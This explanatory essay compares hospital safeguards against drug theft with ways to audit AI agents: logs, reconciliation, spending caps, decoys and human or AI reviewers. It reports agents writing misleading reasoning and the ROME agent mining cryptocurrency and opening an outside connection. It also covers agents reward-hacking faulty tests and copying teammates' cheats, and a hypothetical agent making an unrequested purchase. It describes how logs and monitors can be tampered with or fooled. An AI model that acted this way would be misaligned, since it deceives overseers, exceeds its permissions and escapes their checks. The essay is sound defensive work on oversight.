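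This is a serious problem for any monitoring that relies on the log. Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers can't tamper with the log, and don't study tampering. The assumption may be reasonable for their separate environment, but it would be wrong for most of the agents that Pirch and colleagues tested. An auditor can test the assumption by logging in with the agent's permissions and trying to change an old entry.

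The codes in the last column of the sample log form a hash chain, another safeguard. A program calculates each code from the text of the entry and the code before it. If someone changed line 3 to "40 pumps delivered", its code would no longer match, and recalculating that code would break the match in line 4, and so on to the end of the log.

Someone who controlled the whole file could recalculate all the codes, so the hospital should regularly send the latest code to a separate system. A forger would then have to change that copy too.

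A hash chain reveals changes to log entries but not actions that nobody logged. If the agent can pay suppliers through a route that bypasses the log, every code will still match. The Sydney ward had a similar gap, because the cabinet's log didn't cover the drugs in the safe. An auditor should start by listing every system the agent can reach, then check that each one sends its records to the log, and use planted tests to look for gaps.

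### Whether to trust an agent's stated reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. This text may be useful to auditors because it appears to explain why an agent made a payment, which a bank record can't do. But the same model chose the action and wrote the explanation, and nothing guarantees that the two match. Auditors can't tell from the wording whether the false statement in line 4 of the sample log is a careless mistake or a deliberate lie.

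Zhang and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may record misleading reasoning to hide its intentions. In one of their simulations, a compromised agent tries to persuade another agent to run a command that would destroy a store of data by describing it as routine maintenance. Their monitor flagged every attack run, but it could examine the agents' actions and messages as well as their reasoning, so the result doesn't show how much the reasoning helped. Their warning is plausible, but they didn't measure how often agents' reasoning is misleading, so auditors can't take an error rate from the study.

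Until an auditor has such a rate for the agent, it makes sense to use its reasoning to find problems but not to rule them out. If AP-3 writes that it will skip the delivery check to save time, someone should investigate, since an agent trying to hide a shortcut would probably not announce it. A statement that the delivery is confirmed is much weaker evidence, because an honest agent and a compromised one could both write it. The hospital should check the delivery record instead.

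### The costs of watching

Monitoring has drawbacks for staff that it doesn't have for software. In a survey covered by Diaz (2026) in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched*, 65% of hospital nursing professionals reported behavioural tracking. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), call-centre nurses at the American health company Kaiser Permanente said that surveillance tools and AI put speed and cost savings ahead of quality and safety.

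A log of fentanyl withdrawals collects much less about each nurse than call-centre monitoring does about each worker. But if 1 in 100 hospital staff are stealing, as Protenus estimated, a hospital that adds cameras and behavioural tracking to catch them also watches 99 who have done nothing to justify it. Some of those 99 may resent the suspicion, and the hospital needs their cooperation to keep accurate records and report concerns.

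Recording can also take up nurses' time. In the Sydney study, the median time to take out a drug and, where necessary, prepare it was 331 seconds with the cabinet and 208 with the safe and its paper register, although nurses thought the cabinet was quicker. Lichtner and colleagues caution against reading much into the difference, because they timed few tasks and the two stores held different kinds of drugs.

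Although a hospital can record everything an agent does without worrying about the agent's morale, the log raises a privacy problem because it holds a lot of information about other people. If an agent summarises patients' charts, a complete log of what it reads will contain copies of those charts. The log will also contain the requests that staff type, so a hospital that closely monitors its agents also monitors the staff who use them.

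All this makes the log attractive to thieves. On all four agents that Pirch and colleagues attacked, one user could extract data from other users' sessions. Moving the logs to a separate system protects them from the agent, but it also gives the hospital another store of private data to guard.

Surapani and colleagues suggest encrypting sensitive fields, limiting who can read the logs and for what purpose, and controlling how long the organisation keeps them. They also describe selective recording, which keeps full details of high-risk actions and summaries of the rest. This saves space, but it works only if the organisation has judged the risks correctly beforehand, because an investigator may later need the full details of an action that looked harmless when the organisation set up the log.

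When an agent opens a patient's chart, the hospital can often log which chart it opened, when, and where it sent anything afterwards, without copying the contents. An investigator who needed the diagnosis could look it up in the original chart. This doesn't work as well for emails and web pages from outside, because the sender or owner may delete or change them, and the log may hold the only copy of the message that misled the agent. The hospital should keep that material in full, but encrypt it, restrict who can open it and set a date for deleting it.

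## Reconciling what was taken with what was used

Once a hospital has logged each withdrawal, it can check whether its records account for all of the drug. For a single withdrawal, the calculation is:

missing = dispensed − (administered + wasted + returned)

The cabinet's log records the amount dispensed, and the patient's chart records the amount administered. Returned drugs are unopened ones that staff hand back.

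Suppose a nurse withdraws a 100-microgram vial of fentanyl, charts 50 micrograms as given and records the other 50 as waste. The result is 100 − (50 + 50 + 0) = 0, so nothing appears to be missing. The result would still be zero if she had poured saline down the sink and kept the 50 micrograms, because the formula uses the amounts she entered. If an honest colleague gave the same dose and destroyed the rest but forgot to record the waste, 50 micrograms would appear to be missing. Reconciliation checks only whether the records agree, so it can flag an honest nurse's omission and miss a theft hidden by a false entry.

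Reconciliation is still worth doing. A nurse who pockets a vial leaves a gap in the records unless she also records a false dose or false waste. A false dose needs a patient and a time, and either could conflict with another record.

The hospital has to apply the formula to each withdrawal separately. If one nurse's records are 50 micrograms short and another nurse has charted 50 micrograms more than she withdrew, the two discrepancies cancel out in the ward's total for the shift, and neither problem shows.

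The formula also uses the amount printed on the label. Vials can hold slightly more than that, and Fan and colleagues list this overfill as a source of stolen drugs. If someone takes only the overfill, the records still balance. Under ASHP's 2016 guidelines, hospitals should destroy overfill and document it like other waste.

### Five comparisons between records

The formula covers only a vial's path from the cabinet to the patient. To follow drugs from the wholesaler onwards, Knight and colleagues combined data from up to five kinds of computer system at ten American hospitals. They describe five comparisons.

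The first comparison is between the wholesaler's shipments and the pharmacy's receipts, which can reveal that someone took drugs on the way in. The second is between the records of what left the vault and what went into the cabinet. If a technician takes ten vials from the vault and records loading nine, the records don't match. But if she loads nine and records ten, they do match, and the hospital needs a blind count of the drawer to find the shortage.

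The third compares the cabinet's log with the patient's chart, using the formula above. The fourth compares the times of drug transactions with the employee time clock. A withdrawal by a nurse who had clocked out might mean that she came back for drugs or that someone else used her login, but she may just have stayed late to help a patient.

The fifth compares patients' pain scores with the drugs that staff withdrew for them. Large withdrawals for a patient who reports little pain are suspicious. But staff can exaggerate pain scores, so the comparison is more useful when someone other than the nurse who withdrew the drug recorded the score.

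In a test by Knight and colleagues, software that used the combined data flagged all 22 known thefts. Nurses committed all of them, so the test provides little evidence about whether the first two comparisons catch couriers or pharmacy staff. One of the four health systems also supplied no wholesaler or time-clock data, which ruled out two of the five comparisons there.

### Why honest records disagree

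The systems that hold these records are usually independent. The same drug may have one code in the chart, another in the cabinet and a third at the wholesaler, so someone has to build a list that matches the codes. Usernames need matching too. Knight and colleagues give the example of a nurse who appears under her married name in the charts and her maiden name in the cabinet's records. Without a link between the two names, her withdrawals would seem to have no matching doses.

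Staff have to calculate some quantities before they can compare them. A cabinet may record a bag that holds 1,000 micrograms of fentanyl, while the chart records that the bag ran at 50 micrograms an hour for six hours. The patient received 300 micrograms, and the hospital has to account for the other 700. Skin patches are harder to reconcile because a used patch still contains some of the drug, and nobody on the ward can see how much.

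A program that checks only the withdrawals it can pair with a recorded dose will miss those without one, which are the withdrawals an auditor most wants to see. Knight and colleagues designed their software to keep them in the data.

Before they had this software, the hospitals compared the cabinet's log with the charts by hand for people they already suspected, rather than routinely for everyone. Each person took 4 to 20 hours to check. Users said the software cut this to between 10 and 30 minutes. Knight and May work for Invistics, which sells the software, but a large saving is plausible because most of the work is looking up and matching entries.

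Even good matching leaves gaps nobody can explain. Fan and colleagues cite an American endoscopy clinic that couldn't account for $10,000 worth of the anaesthetic propofol over four weeks.

### When hospitals count

Comparing records can't show what is actually in the drawer, so hospitals also count their stock. ASHP's 2016 guidelines recommend this schedule:

| What staff count | How often |
|---|---|
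| A drawer in a dispensing cabinet | Blind count every time someone opens it |
| Everything in the cabinet | Weekly |
| Drugs stored outside cabinets | Every shift change, by two people |
| The pharmacy vault | At least monthly |
| All controlled substances in the hospital | Every two years, as federal rules require |

Cabinets that release one dose at a time don't need the blind count at each opening. The 2022 revision appears to keep the weekly count for drugs that staff haven't verified by blind count, judging by McCanna and Still's blog post for the software company Bluesight, *What Does ASHP's Revised Drug Diversion Guidelines Mean for Your Hospital?* ISMP Canada is stricter and wants staff to count the drugs in every patient care area at each shift handover.

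More counting is not always better. McCanna and Still point out that people miscount, which creates new discrepancies. ISMP Canada warns that one wrong count carries over into every later record. If a nurse enters ten vials when the drawer holds nine, the next person to count correctly will report a missing vial that was never there, and suspicion may fall on someone who did nothing wrong.

Deadlines for explaining a discrepancy are short because people forget what happened and go home. ASHP wants staff to resolve discrepancies by the end of the shift if possible, and a supervisor to check that the explanation is legitimate. If staff can't explain one, they should tell the pharmacy immediately, and pharmacy and ward managers should resolve it within 24 to 72 hours. Under ISMP Canada's guide, staff stay in the area until they have resolved the discrepancy or a manager lets them go. Nursing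 guidance from Vanderbilt University's medical centre (VUMC, 2022) also sets the end of the shift as the deadline for cabinet discrepancies, but requires staff to report missing drugs to managers at once.

The supervisor's check is important because staff can meet a deadline without finding out what happened, as the Sydney nurses did by entering "error".

Counting vials also won't reveal a nurse who withdraws a vial properly, charts it as given and keeps it, because the number left in the drawer still matches the cabinet's record. To find her, a hospital has to compare that record with others, which hospitals do less often. ASHP recommends comparing cabinet activity with administration records at least monthly, and ISMP Canada recommends reconciling records across systems at least quarterly. A hospital might therefore notice a missing vial within hours but take weeks to notice a falsely charted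 dose, if it notices at all.

### Why the wholesaler's own statement matters

Pharmacies compare each invoice with the order and with what arrived. If a dishonest buyer destroys the paperwork for an order, this comparison can't reveal that order, because the remaining documents still match.

The wholesaler keeps its own sales records, which the buyer can't edit. ASHP therefore recommends checking invoices against the wholesaler's statements or purchase history. If the hospital has ten invoices and the statement lists eleven, someone has to explain the eleventh. The statement should go directly to a person who doesn't order drugs, because a buyer who received it first could alter it.

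Many hospitals don't work with their wholesaler to validate orders. In the survey by Bastow and colleagues, 53% of respondents from single hospitals said they did, compared with 80% of those from health systems. About 56% of the single hospitals compared invoices with purchase orders daily, while health systems most often did so monthly. About 6% of each group never compared them.

The person who reconciles the records may be the one stealing drugs. ISMP Canada mentions managers who failed to flag problems because they were stealing drugs themselves, and suggests rotating auditors.

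### Independent records of what an agent did

An agent's own account of its work, like the pharmacy's file of invoices, can be consistent and still leave something out. Neely (2026) argues in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* that people in a dispute will want to know who authorised the transaction, within what limits, and what happened.

For money, the independent record is the bank statement. An auditor should check that every payment on the statement appears in the agent log, to find payments that bypassed the log. The auditor should also check that every logged payment appears on the statement, to find payments that the agent reported but never made.

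The two records will often disagree for innocent reasons, as cabinet records and patient charts do. The bank may post a payment a day late, deduct a fee or combine several invoices into one transfer. Names may not match either. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October 2026 that AI agents that large American banks had not vetted were getting into their customers' accounts. According to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, many customers had probably given an agent their username and password. A payment made that way could appear on the statement as the customer's own.

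The cloud provider's bill shows how much computing power the organisation used, but it may not show what the power was used for. A job scheduler, the software that decides which programs run on which machines, can help show this. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a system for training agents that runs each one as a separate job on Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing groups of computers. The system saves logs from Kubernetes alongside its recordings of what the agents did. Its developers added this monitoring because of problems such as reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the task properly.

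An auditor could use scheduler records much as a hospital uses its time clock. A job needs an explanation if it started when the agent had no task or continued after the task ended. A job far too large for its task, such as forty hours of computing to summarise one letter, also needs an explanation, as would a large dose for a patient in little pain.

Network traffic is the fourth independent record. A firewall or similar device can log which outside computers an agent's machine contacts, when, and how much it sends. If the agent's log shows connections only to the bank and the accounting system, but the firewall also recorded a long connection to an unknown address, the agent's log is incomplete.

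### The ROME cryptocurrency case

ROME is an AI model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba that carries out multi-step software tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, reports that network records revealed ROME using resources outside its task. This is one of the clearest documented cases of an agent doing so.

Early one morning during ROME's training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The developers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured server or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several training runs with no clear pattern.

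The developers then matched the times of the firewall's alerts with their own system records and recordings of the training. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the model had started the actions that led to the traffic, although they were neither part of its instructions nor necessary for any of its tasks.

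The agent had used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside computer. This kind of connection can let the outside computer reach the machine despite a firewall that blocks incoming traffic. The developers attribute this behaviour to trial-and-error training, in which the agent found these actions without anyone prompting it to.

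Neither the firewall records nor the agent's logs were enough on their own. The firewall records showed that the traffic came from the training servers, but not that the agent had caused it. The agent's logs contained that evidence, but nobody knew to look for it until the firewall raised the alarm. The developers note that their first warning did not come from the metrics they used to monitor training.

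A cloud bill might not have revealed the mining, because the developers had already set aside the processors for training. If they paid a fixed hourly price, the charge would have been the same whether the machines trained a model or mined cryptocurrency, and a scheduler might have listed both as training. To find the loss by reconciliation, they would have had to compare the computing power used with the training work completed. The paper reports that mining raised costs, but not by how much or how long it went on, so it's hard to judge how large a gap that comparison would have found.

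### When every dollar reconciles

Suppose a clerk asks AP-3, the hospital's invoice agent, to pay three invoices. One is a blurry scan. To read it, AP-3 buys a year's subscription to a document-scanning service on the approved supplier list. It then pays the three invoices and logs everything accurately.

| Payment | Agent log | Bank statement | Clerk's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linen service | $12,400 | $12,400 | $12,400 |
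| Oxygen supplier | $8,150 | $8,150 | $8,150 |
| Syringe supplier | $3,600 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Scanning service | $1,900 | $1,900 | None |
| Total | $26,050 | $26,050 | $24,150 |

The log and the bank statement agree on every payment, so the amount missing is zero. But nobody asked for the subscription. To find it, the hospital needs a second calculation:

unassigned = total paid − payments that match an assigned task

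Here that is $26,050 − $24,150 = $1,900. This figure doesn't settle whether the purchase was misuse or a sensible way to read a blurry invoice, which someone at the hospital should get to decide.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes the same problem for a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The companies may also use different labels for the same customer, or recognise the agent's provider without knowing which agent placed the order.

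Fortune proposes turning the request into limits that other companies' systems can check, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The user approves these limits before the agent starts, and the provider signs a record that connects the user, the agent and the task. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to record their actions in real time, but it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence connecting different companies' records.

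The hospital has an easier job, because it controls both the task and the payment. Its accounting system could give each invoice a task number that the agent must attach to the payment. The number should work only once, for one supplier and one amount. AP-3 would then have had to ask for a new number to buy the subscription.

The agent must not be able to create task numbers or choose freely among them. A nurse who steals a drug can often find a real patient to charge it to, and an agent that could use any open task number could do much the same. A task number also doesn't prove that the bill was genuine, so the hospital would still have to compare the invoice for the infusion pumps with the purchase order and the delivery record, which accountants call a three-way match.

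### How often to check

The longer the hospital waits between checks, the more it can lose before anyone notices. It can estimate the worst case with a simple formula:

possible loss = maximum rate of use × time between checks

Suppose a nurse could withdraw at most four vials of fentanyl an hour. If the hospital reconciles her withdrawals at the end of each 12-hour shift, she could take up to 48 vials before the check. If it reconciles them once a week and she works three shifts, she could take up to 144. She would probably attract attention long before that, because she has to walk to the cabinet, log in and choose a patient each time.

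An agent has no such delays. Suppose AP-3 can make six payments a minute of up to $100,000 each. It could then spend $600,000 a minute, or $36 million an hour, so it could empty the account long before a daily check. To keep the possible loss below $200,000 by checking alone, the hospital would have to reconcile the account every 20 seconds. Few banks would have complete records that quickly, and nobody could investigate a discrepancy before the next check.

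If the hospital can't check fast enough, it has to limit how much the agent can spend between checks. If the hospital's ordinary bills come to about $150,000 a day, it could set a cap of $200,000, after which the payment system refuses all payments until a person has reconciled the account. The most it could lose between checks is then $200,000, however fast the agent works.

If the $200,000 daily cap resets automatically at midnight but staff reconcile only once a week, the agent could spend $1.4 million before anyone checks. If ten copies of the agent each have their own cap, they could spend $2 million a day between them, so the copies should share one cap. The software that enforces the cap also has to be outside the agent's control.

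A limit on each transaction isn't enough. Neely describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent had permission to process refunds under $25. At ten refunds a minute, such an agent could give away almost $15,000 in an hour.

A cap also can't be lower than the agent's legitimate spending, so a hospital with large bills could lose a lot. It can reduce the possible loss by setting smaller caps for each supplier and having a person approve the largest payments. But a low cap could block an urgent payment to the oxygen supplier.

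The formula assumes that the check detects the misuse. If a nurse charts stolen fentanyl as given, or an agent pays a false invoice that matches a false delivery record, repeating the same check more often won't stop the loss.

### Data that nobody can count

Reconciliation works for money and computing power, but copied data leaves nothing missing. Two measures can partly replace the count.

One method is to plant decoy records, which security specialists sometimes call honeytokens. The hospital adds charts for patients who don't exist, and the system alerts someone whenever an agent opens one. No task should involve those patients, so even one access is suspicious.

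Decoys are much better at catching bulk copying than small leaks. Suppose the hospital hides 10 decoys among 10,000 charts. An agent that copies 1,000 charts at random has a 90% chance of missing any particular decoy and about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of missing all ten, so the hospital would catch it about 65% of the time. If the agent copied only 100 charts, the chance of catching it would fall to about 10%. Decoys would not catch an agent that leaked only the chart it was supposed to be reading, because it would never open one.

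Decoy charts also create practical problems. An agent with a legitimate reason to search every chart will open the decoys and set off false alarms. The decoys have to look real, but they must not distort the hospital's statistics or lead someone to order drugs for an imaginary patient. The hospital also has to keep the list of decoys where the agent can't read it.

A decoy can also be a password that opens nothing. If anyone tries it, the hospital knows that someone has copied it, though not when. The decoy won't reveal a thief who uses only the real passwords.

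The other measure is to limit how much data the agent can send out, which, as with money, caps the possible loss between checks. The hospital can measure what passes through the network even though it can't measure what the agent remembers. If a typical chart contains 20 kilobytes of text, a limit of one megabyte a day allows about 50 charts to leave, or possibly more if the text is compressed. An agent that needs to send only short payment instructions could have a much lower limit.

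Volume is a poor measure of harm, however. One brain scan may take up more space than thousands of written charts, while the password to the hospital's bank account fits on a single line. A limit on outgoing data can stop an agent from copying the whole patient database but not from leaking a password. To prevent that leak, the hospital has to keep the password away from the agent.

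## Witnesses, assays and other checks that the record is true

Reconciliation can't catch a thief whose false entries agree with each other. To find out whether an entry is true, someone has to check it against the drug or the patient. When staff destroy leftover drugs, hospitals mostly rely on a witness to make that check.

The witness is supposed to read the label on the syringe, see how much is in it, watch a colleague empty it, and sign. Breve, LeQuang and Batastini (2022), in *Controlled Substance Waste*, write that American federal rules require two employees to watch when a facility destroys controlled substances on site. They also say that only some health systems require witnessing, so practice seems to vary. They consider waste one of the weakest points in the handling of these drugs.

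### What the witness sees

For *Time and Motion Analysis of Controlled Substance Disposals*, Cu and colleagues watched 55 disposals at one dispensing cabinet in the recovery area of San Francisco's veterans' hospital over six weeks in May and June 2025. They noted who typed the details into the cabinet and whether anyone showed the witness the label and the volume of drug in the syringe.

| What the witness was shown | Disposals | Share |
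|---|---|---|
| Label and volume | 23 | 41.8% |
| Label only | 6 | 10.9% |
| Volume only | 5 | 9.1% |
| Neither | 21 | 38.2% |

In 44 of the 55 disposals (80%), the person holding the drug entered all the data. In 16 of those 44, that person did not show the witness the label or the volume, so the witness probably added only a name to the record. None of the 55 disposals led to a discrepancy, so the records balanced whether or not the witness had checked anything.

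Staff thought their colleagues were more careful than the observations suggested. In the 28 surveys returned out of 61 sent, the median estimate was that colleagues read the label in 78% of disposals and the volume in 75%. The observers saw someone show the label in only 53% and the volume in 51%. The two measures aren't quite the same, since a witness can read a label that nobody holds up.

About half the witnesses were caring for patients when a colleague asked for their help. The average wait for a witness was 32 seconds, but one person waited nine minutes.

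The study is small and covers one cabinet, so other hospitals may do better or worse. The staff had agreed to be observed and may have been more careful than usual. The researchers didn't measure theft, so they can't say whether better witnessing would reduce it. They suggest cameras as one way to make disposals more dependable. Three of the nine researchers have a financial interest in camera or sensor technology for clinical use, which is a reason for caution about that suggestion, though probably not about the counts.

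### Why colleagues don't check each other

Witnesses may also skip the check because they trust the person who asked. Francis and colleagues surveyed staff in two Toronto emergency departments about 15 tasks that are vulnerable to theft, such as taking a drug from the cabinet, finding a witness and recording waste. Nurses who did all 15 tasks made up 43 of the 59 staff in the analysis at one hospital and 24 of 57 at the other. Doctors and pharmacists mostly wrote or reviewed orders, which left nurses to check other nurses. A nurse who questions a colleague's syringe may later need that colleague to witness her own waste.

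Francis and colleagues argue that close working relationships make staff less vigilant, and that staff often carry out another profession's decision without looking at it closely. They cite a nurse who stole drugs from her hospital's supply cabinet while her colleagues covered for the discrepancies in her records.

The argument is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. Respondents reported which tasks they did and how often, but weren't asked whom they worked with or trusted. The researchers also suggest that when many people do a task, more of them might notice a theft, but it is harder to tell who is responsible for a discrepancy. They have no data on thefts to show which effect is larger. The survey does show who is in a position to check whom, which could help a hospital choose witnesses from outside the group that handles the drugs.

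About 70% of the staff were confident in their unit's safeguards, and 68% said they would report a colleague they suspected. Most of the others answered "maybe". People may overstate their willingness to report, so the true share could be lower.

Making witnesses easier to find might also help. *Pyxis Proximity Improves Narcotic Waste Compliance Among Anesthesia Personnel* (Parikh, Scorsese and colleagues, 2024) studied a hospital in New York State where anaesthesia staff had to dispose of leftover drugs at a remote cabinet in the operating area, which recovery nurses couldn't enter to act as witnesses. The hospital added a cabinet and a waste bin in the recovery area, and the researchers surveyed 78 anaesthesia clinicians about three months later. The typical clinician reported carrying leftover drugs for less than 10 minutes after an operation, down from 10 to 20 minutes. Clinicians also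 said they found a witness faster and were less likely to save up leftovers until the end of a shift. Disposing of leftovers sooner gives a thief less time to swap the contents of a syringe.

The evidence for these improvements is weak because the clinicians described both periods from memory. Even those who had never used the new cabinet said they now carried drugs for less time, so faulty memory or some other change may explain part of the result. Nobody measured whether witnesses looked at the syringes, although the paper's title mentions compliance. The new cabinet may not have made witnesses more independent either, since all 33 trainee anaesthetists in the survey said their witness was another trainee most or all of the time.

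A hospital could make the witness's signature more reliable by having the witness, rather than the holder, read the syringe and type in the drug and volume. In San Francisco, the witness entered the data alone in only 6 of the 55 disposals.

### Testing the drug itself

Even a careful witness can't tell fentanyl from saline by looking. An assay is a chemical test that identifies a drug and measures how much of it a sample contains. Staff can return syringes of leftover drug to the pharmacy instead of emptying them into a sink, and the pharmacy tests some at random.

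Random testing works well against a thief who keeps stealing. Suppose the pharmacy tests 1 in 20 returned syringes, and a nurse returns one syringe of saline in place of fentanyl every shift. The pharmacy has about a 64% chance of testing at least one of her syringes within 20 shifts (1 − 0.95^20) and a 95% chance within 60. The pharmacy has to choose the syringes unpredictably, or she will return real fentanyl on the days it tests.

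The assay also has to measure concentration, because a thief can take half the drug and top up the syringe with saline. This is difficult with fentanyl, which is so potent that the usual injection contains only about one part drug to 20,000 parts liquid. Parikh and colleagues suggest that Raman spectroscopy, which identifies a chemical from how it scatters laser light, could one day let a clinician check waste quickly without a witness, but they didn't test it.

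An assay can only test what staff return. If a nurse injects a patient with saline and keeps the whole dose, the pharmacy gets no syringe to test. Tamper-evident packaging, such as a cap that can't go back on once removed, can reveal that someone opened a container before it reached the bedside. It doesn't show who opened it, and it gives no protection after a nurse has properly broken the seal.

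The hospital can also ask patients whether their pain went away. Someone other than the nurse who gave the drug should ask, and compare the answers with the charted doses. One patient still in pain is weak evidence of diversion, since people respond differently to the same dose. But if one nurse's patients regularly report less relief than other patients who had the same operation, the hospital should find out why. At the Yale fertility clinic, such questions might have exposed the saline in the vials. The check is less useful in intensive care, where many patients are too sedated to answer.

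### The Medford tap-water case

Counting would have missed the substitution alleged in the Oregon case, in which a nurse in Medford is accused of replacing fentanyl with tap water. OPB's *Medford nurse arrested in drug diversion case* (2024) reported that Asante Rogue Regional Medical Center contacted police in December 2023 after noticing a high number of bloodstream infections in patients with central lines, which are tubes that carry drugs into a large vein. InvestigateWest's *Oregon patients needed fentanyl but got tap water* reported, based on patients' accounts and the hospital's letters to them, that the substitution may have gone on for nearly two years or more.

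If the allegation is true, the hospital could have counted the right number of containers and charted the right volume for each patient. The alarm came from the infections, which unsterile water can cause. If a thief had used sterile saline instead, the patients would still have gone without pain relief, but there might have been no infections to alert anyone.

A grand jury indicted a former nurse on 44 counts of second-degree assault, one for each of 44 patients, and the nurse pleaded not guilty. Sixteen of the patients later died. ABC News' *An Oregon nurse faces assault charges that she stole fentanyl* reports that the authorities did not bring homicide charges because investigators couldn't establish that the infections caused the deaths. Eighteen plaintiffs, nine of them estates of patients who died, are suing the hospital, according to ABC News' *Oregon hospital hit with $303M lawsuit*.

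The case had not gone to trial as of 9 September 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *Fight over Asante infection records* (2026) reports that disputes over evidence prevented a trial planned for that month, and that the next hearing was due in October. The defence wants the hospital's infection records because the hospital reported 22 infections to the state for the period in which the nurse is accused of causing 44. The hospital calls the request a fishing expedition. Infections can reveal a theft that balanced records hide, but this check also depends on an accurate count, which the two sides dispute.

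### People who approve an agent's actions

Suppose AP-3, the hospital's invoice agent, asks a finance manager to approve an $86,000 payment for infusion pumps and writes, "Delivery confirmed, payment due." If the manager approves it because of that message, the record shows the manager's name, but all the information came from the agent. The same problem occurs when a witness signs for the disposal of a leftover drug without seeing the syringe.

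*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in use show only a single line containing the raw command. Some just ask, "Allow this action?" Even when the command is shown, it can leave out much of what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a set-up program, which looks routine but, if approved, allows whatever code is in the file. Problems with user review contributed to the incident in 105 of the 290 reports that the paper analysed. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

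Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention that comes from clicking "approve" too often. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. A better measure is how often they approve requests they should refuse.

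*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond what the agent should have done (40%) when the software asked them about each action as it came up. Among the first 94 participants analysed, those who wrote their own permission policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those asked about each action.

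Some products stop asking for approval once a user has approved the same kind of action. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or deadline pressure instead of growing trust. A product that treats them as a sign of trust may remove the check when the user has stopped paying attention.

The manager should get fewer approval requests, with more information in each. For the pumps, the approval screen should show the invoice, the result of a search of the delivery records, and the supplier's approved bank details next to the account that AP-3 wants to pay. Software that AP-3 can't influence should fetch all of these. The manager would then see that no delivery was found, whatever AP-3 wrote. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a screen that also links each request to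 the agent's earlier steps and shows their combined effect. This could expose an agent that adds a false supplier on Monday and pays it on Tuesday.

### AI models as reviewers

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired. Claude Code's auto mode uses one to decide which actions can go ahead without asking the user, and Anthropic reports that it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. According to a blog post by Hyrax, a software vendor, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (14%), while the AI reviewer blocked 937 (89%) and let 116 through. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the AI reviewer's rate stayed the same. These figures are second-hand, and Anthropic sells the product.

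A second reviewer adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two reviewers each miss 10% of false invoices, 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, and 10% when they miss the same invoices. Two copies of one model might misread the same blurry scan, or both follow instructions that a fraudster hid in an email. A model from another company might reduce the overlap, but models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses. An auditor can measure the overlap by giving both models the same planted errors.

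The reviewer also needs to see the original documents, because a reviewer that reads only AP-3's summary is in the same position as the finance manager.

### What happens when agents see each other cheat

Organisations that run many agents could have them check each other's work, as nurses do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how agents behave when they can see a teammate cheat. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six commercial AI models. Vaid registered the designs and predictions in advance.

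Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade agents from getting around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In other experiments, agents could read a shared file of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected by the system. Once the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

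Vaid then had an AI reviewer read the submissions. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although it ran on the same model as the agents it checked. This is some evidence against the worry about shared blind spots. But the cheats were easy to recognise because they broke a written rule and were visible in the code, whereas a false invoice can look exactly like a real one.

Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. After seeing a cheat in the shared file, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated too. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. A hospital would have a similar problem if it posted descriptions of failed thefts on the ward noticeboard.

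Warnings from honest agents worked better, if they came early enough. With one unlabelled cheat in the shared file, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two. But when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore recommends that warnings reach the team before the system accepts any work, and suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared file helps.

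These percentages probably won't carry over to an agent that pays invoices. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. Models also differed a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Relying on agents to report each other would be unwise. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of OpenAI agents that used a message board to share ways to cheat, and finds no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others.

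### Checking what the agent actually did

An auditor can do the equivalent of an assay on an agent by inspecting the result of its work, or by redoing some of the work and comparing the answers.

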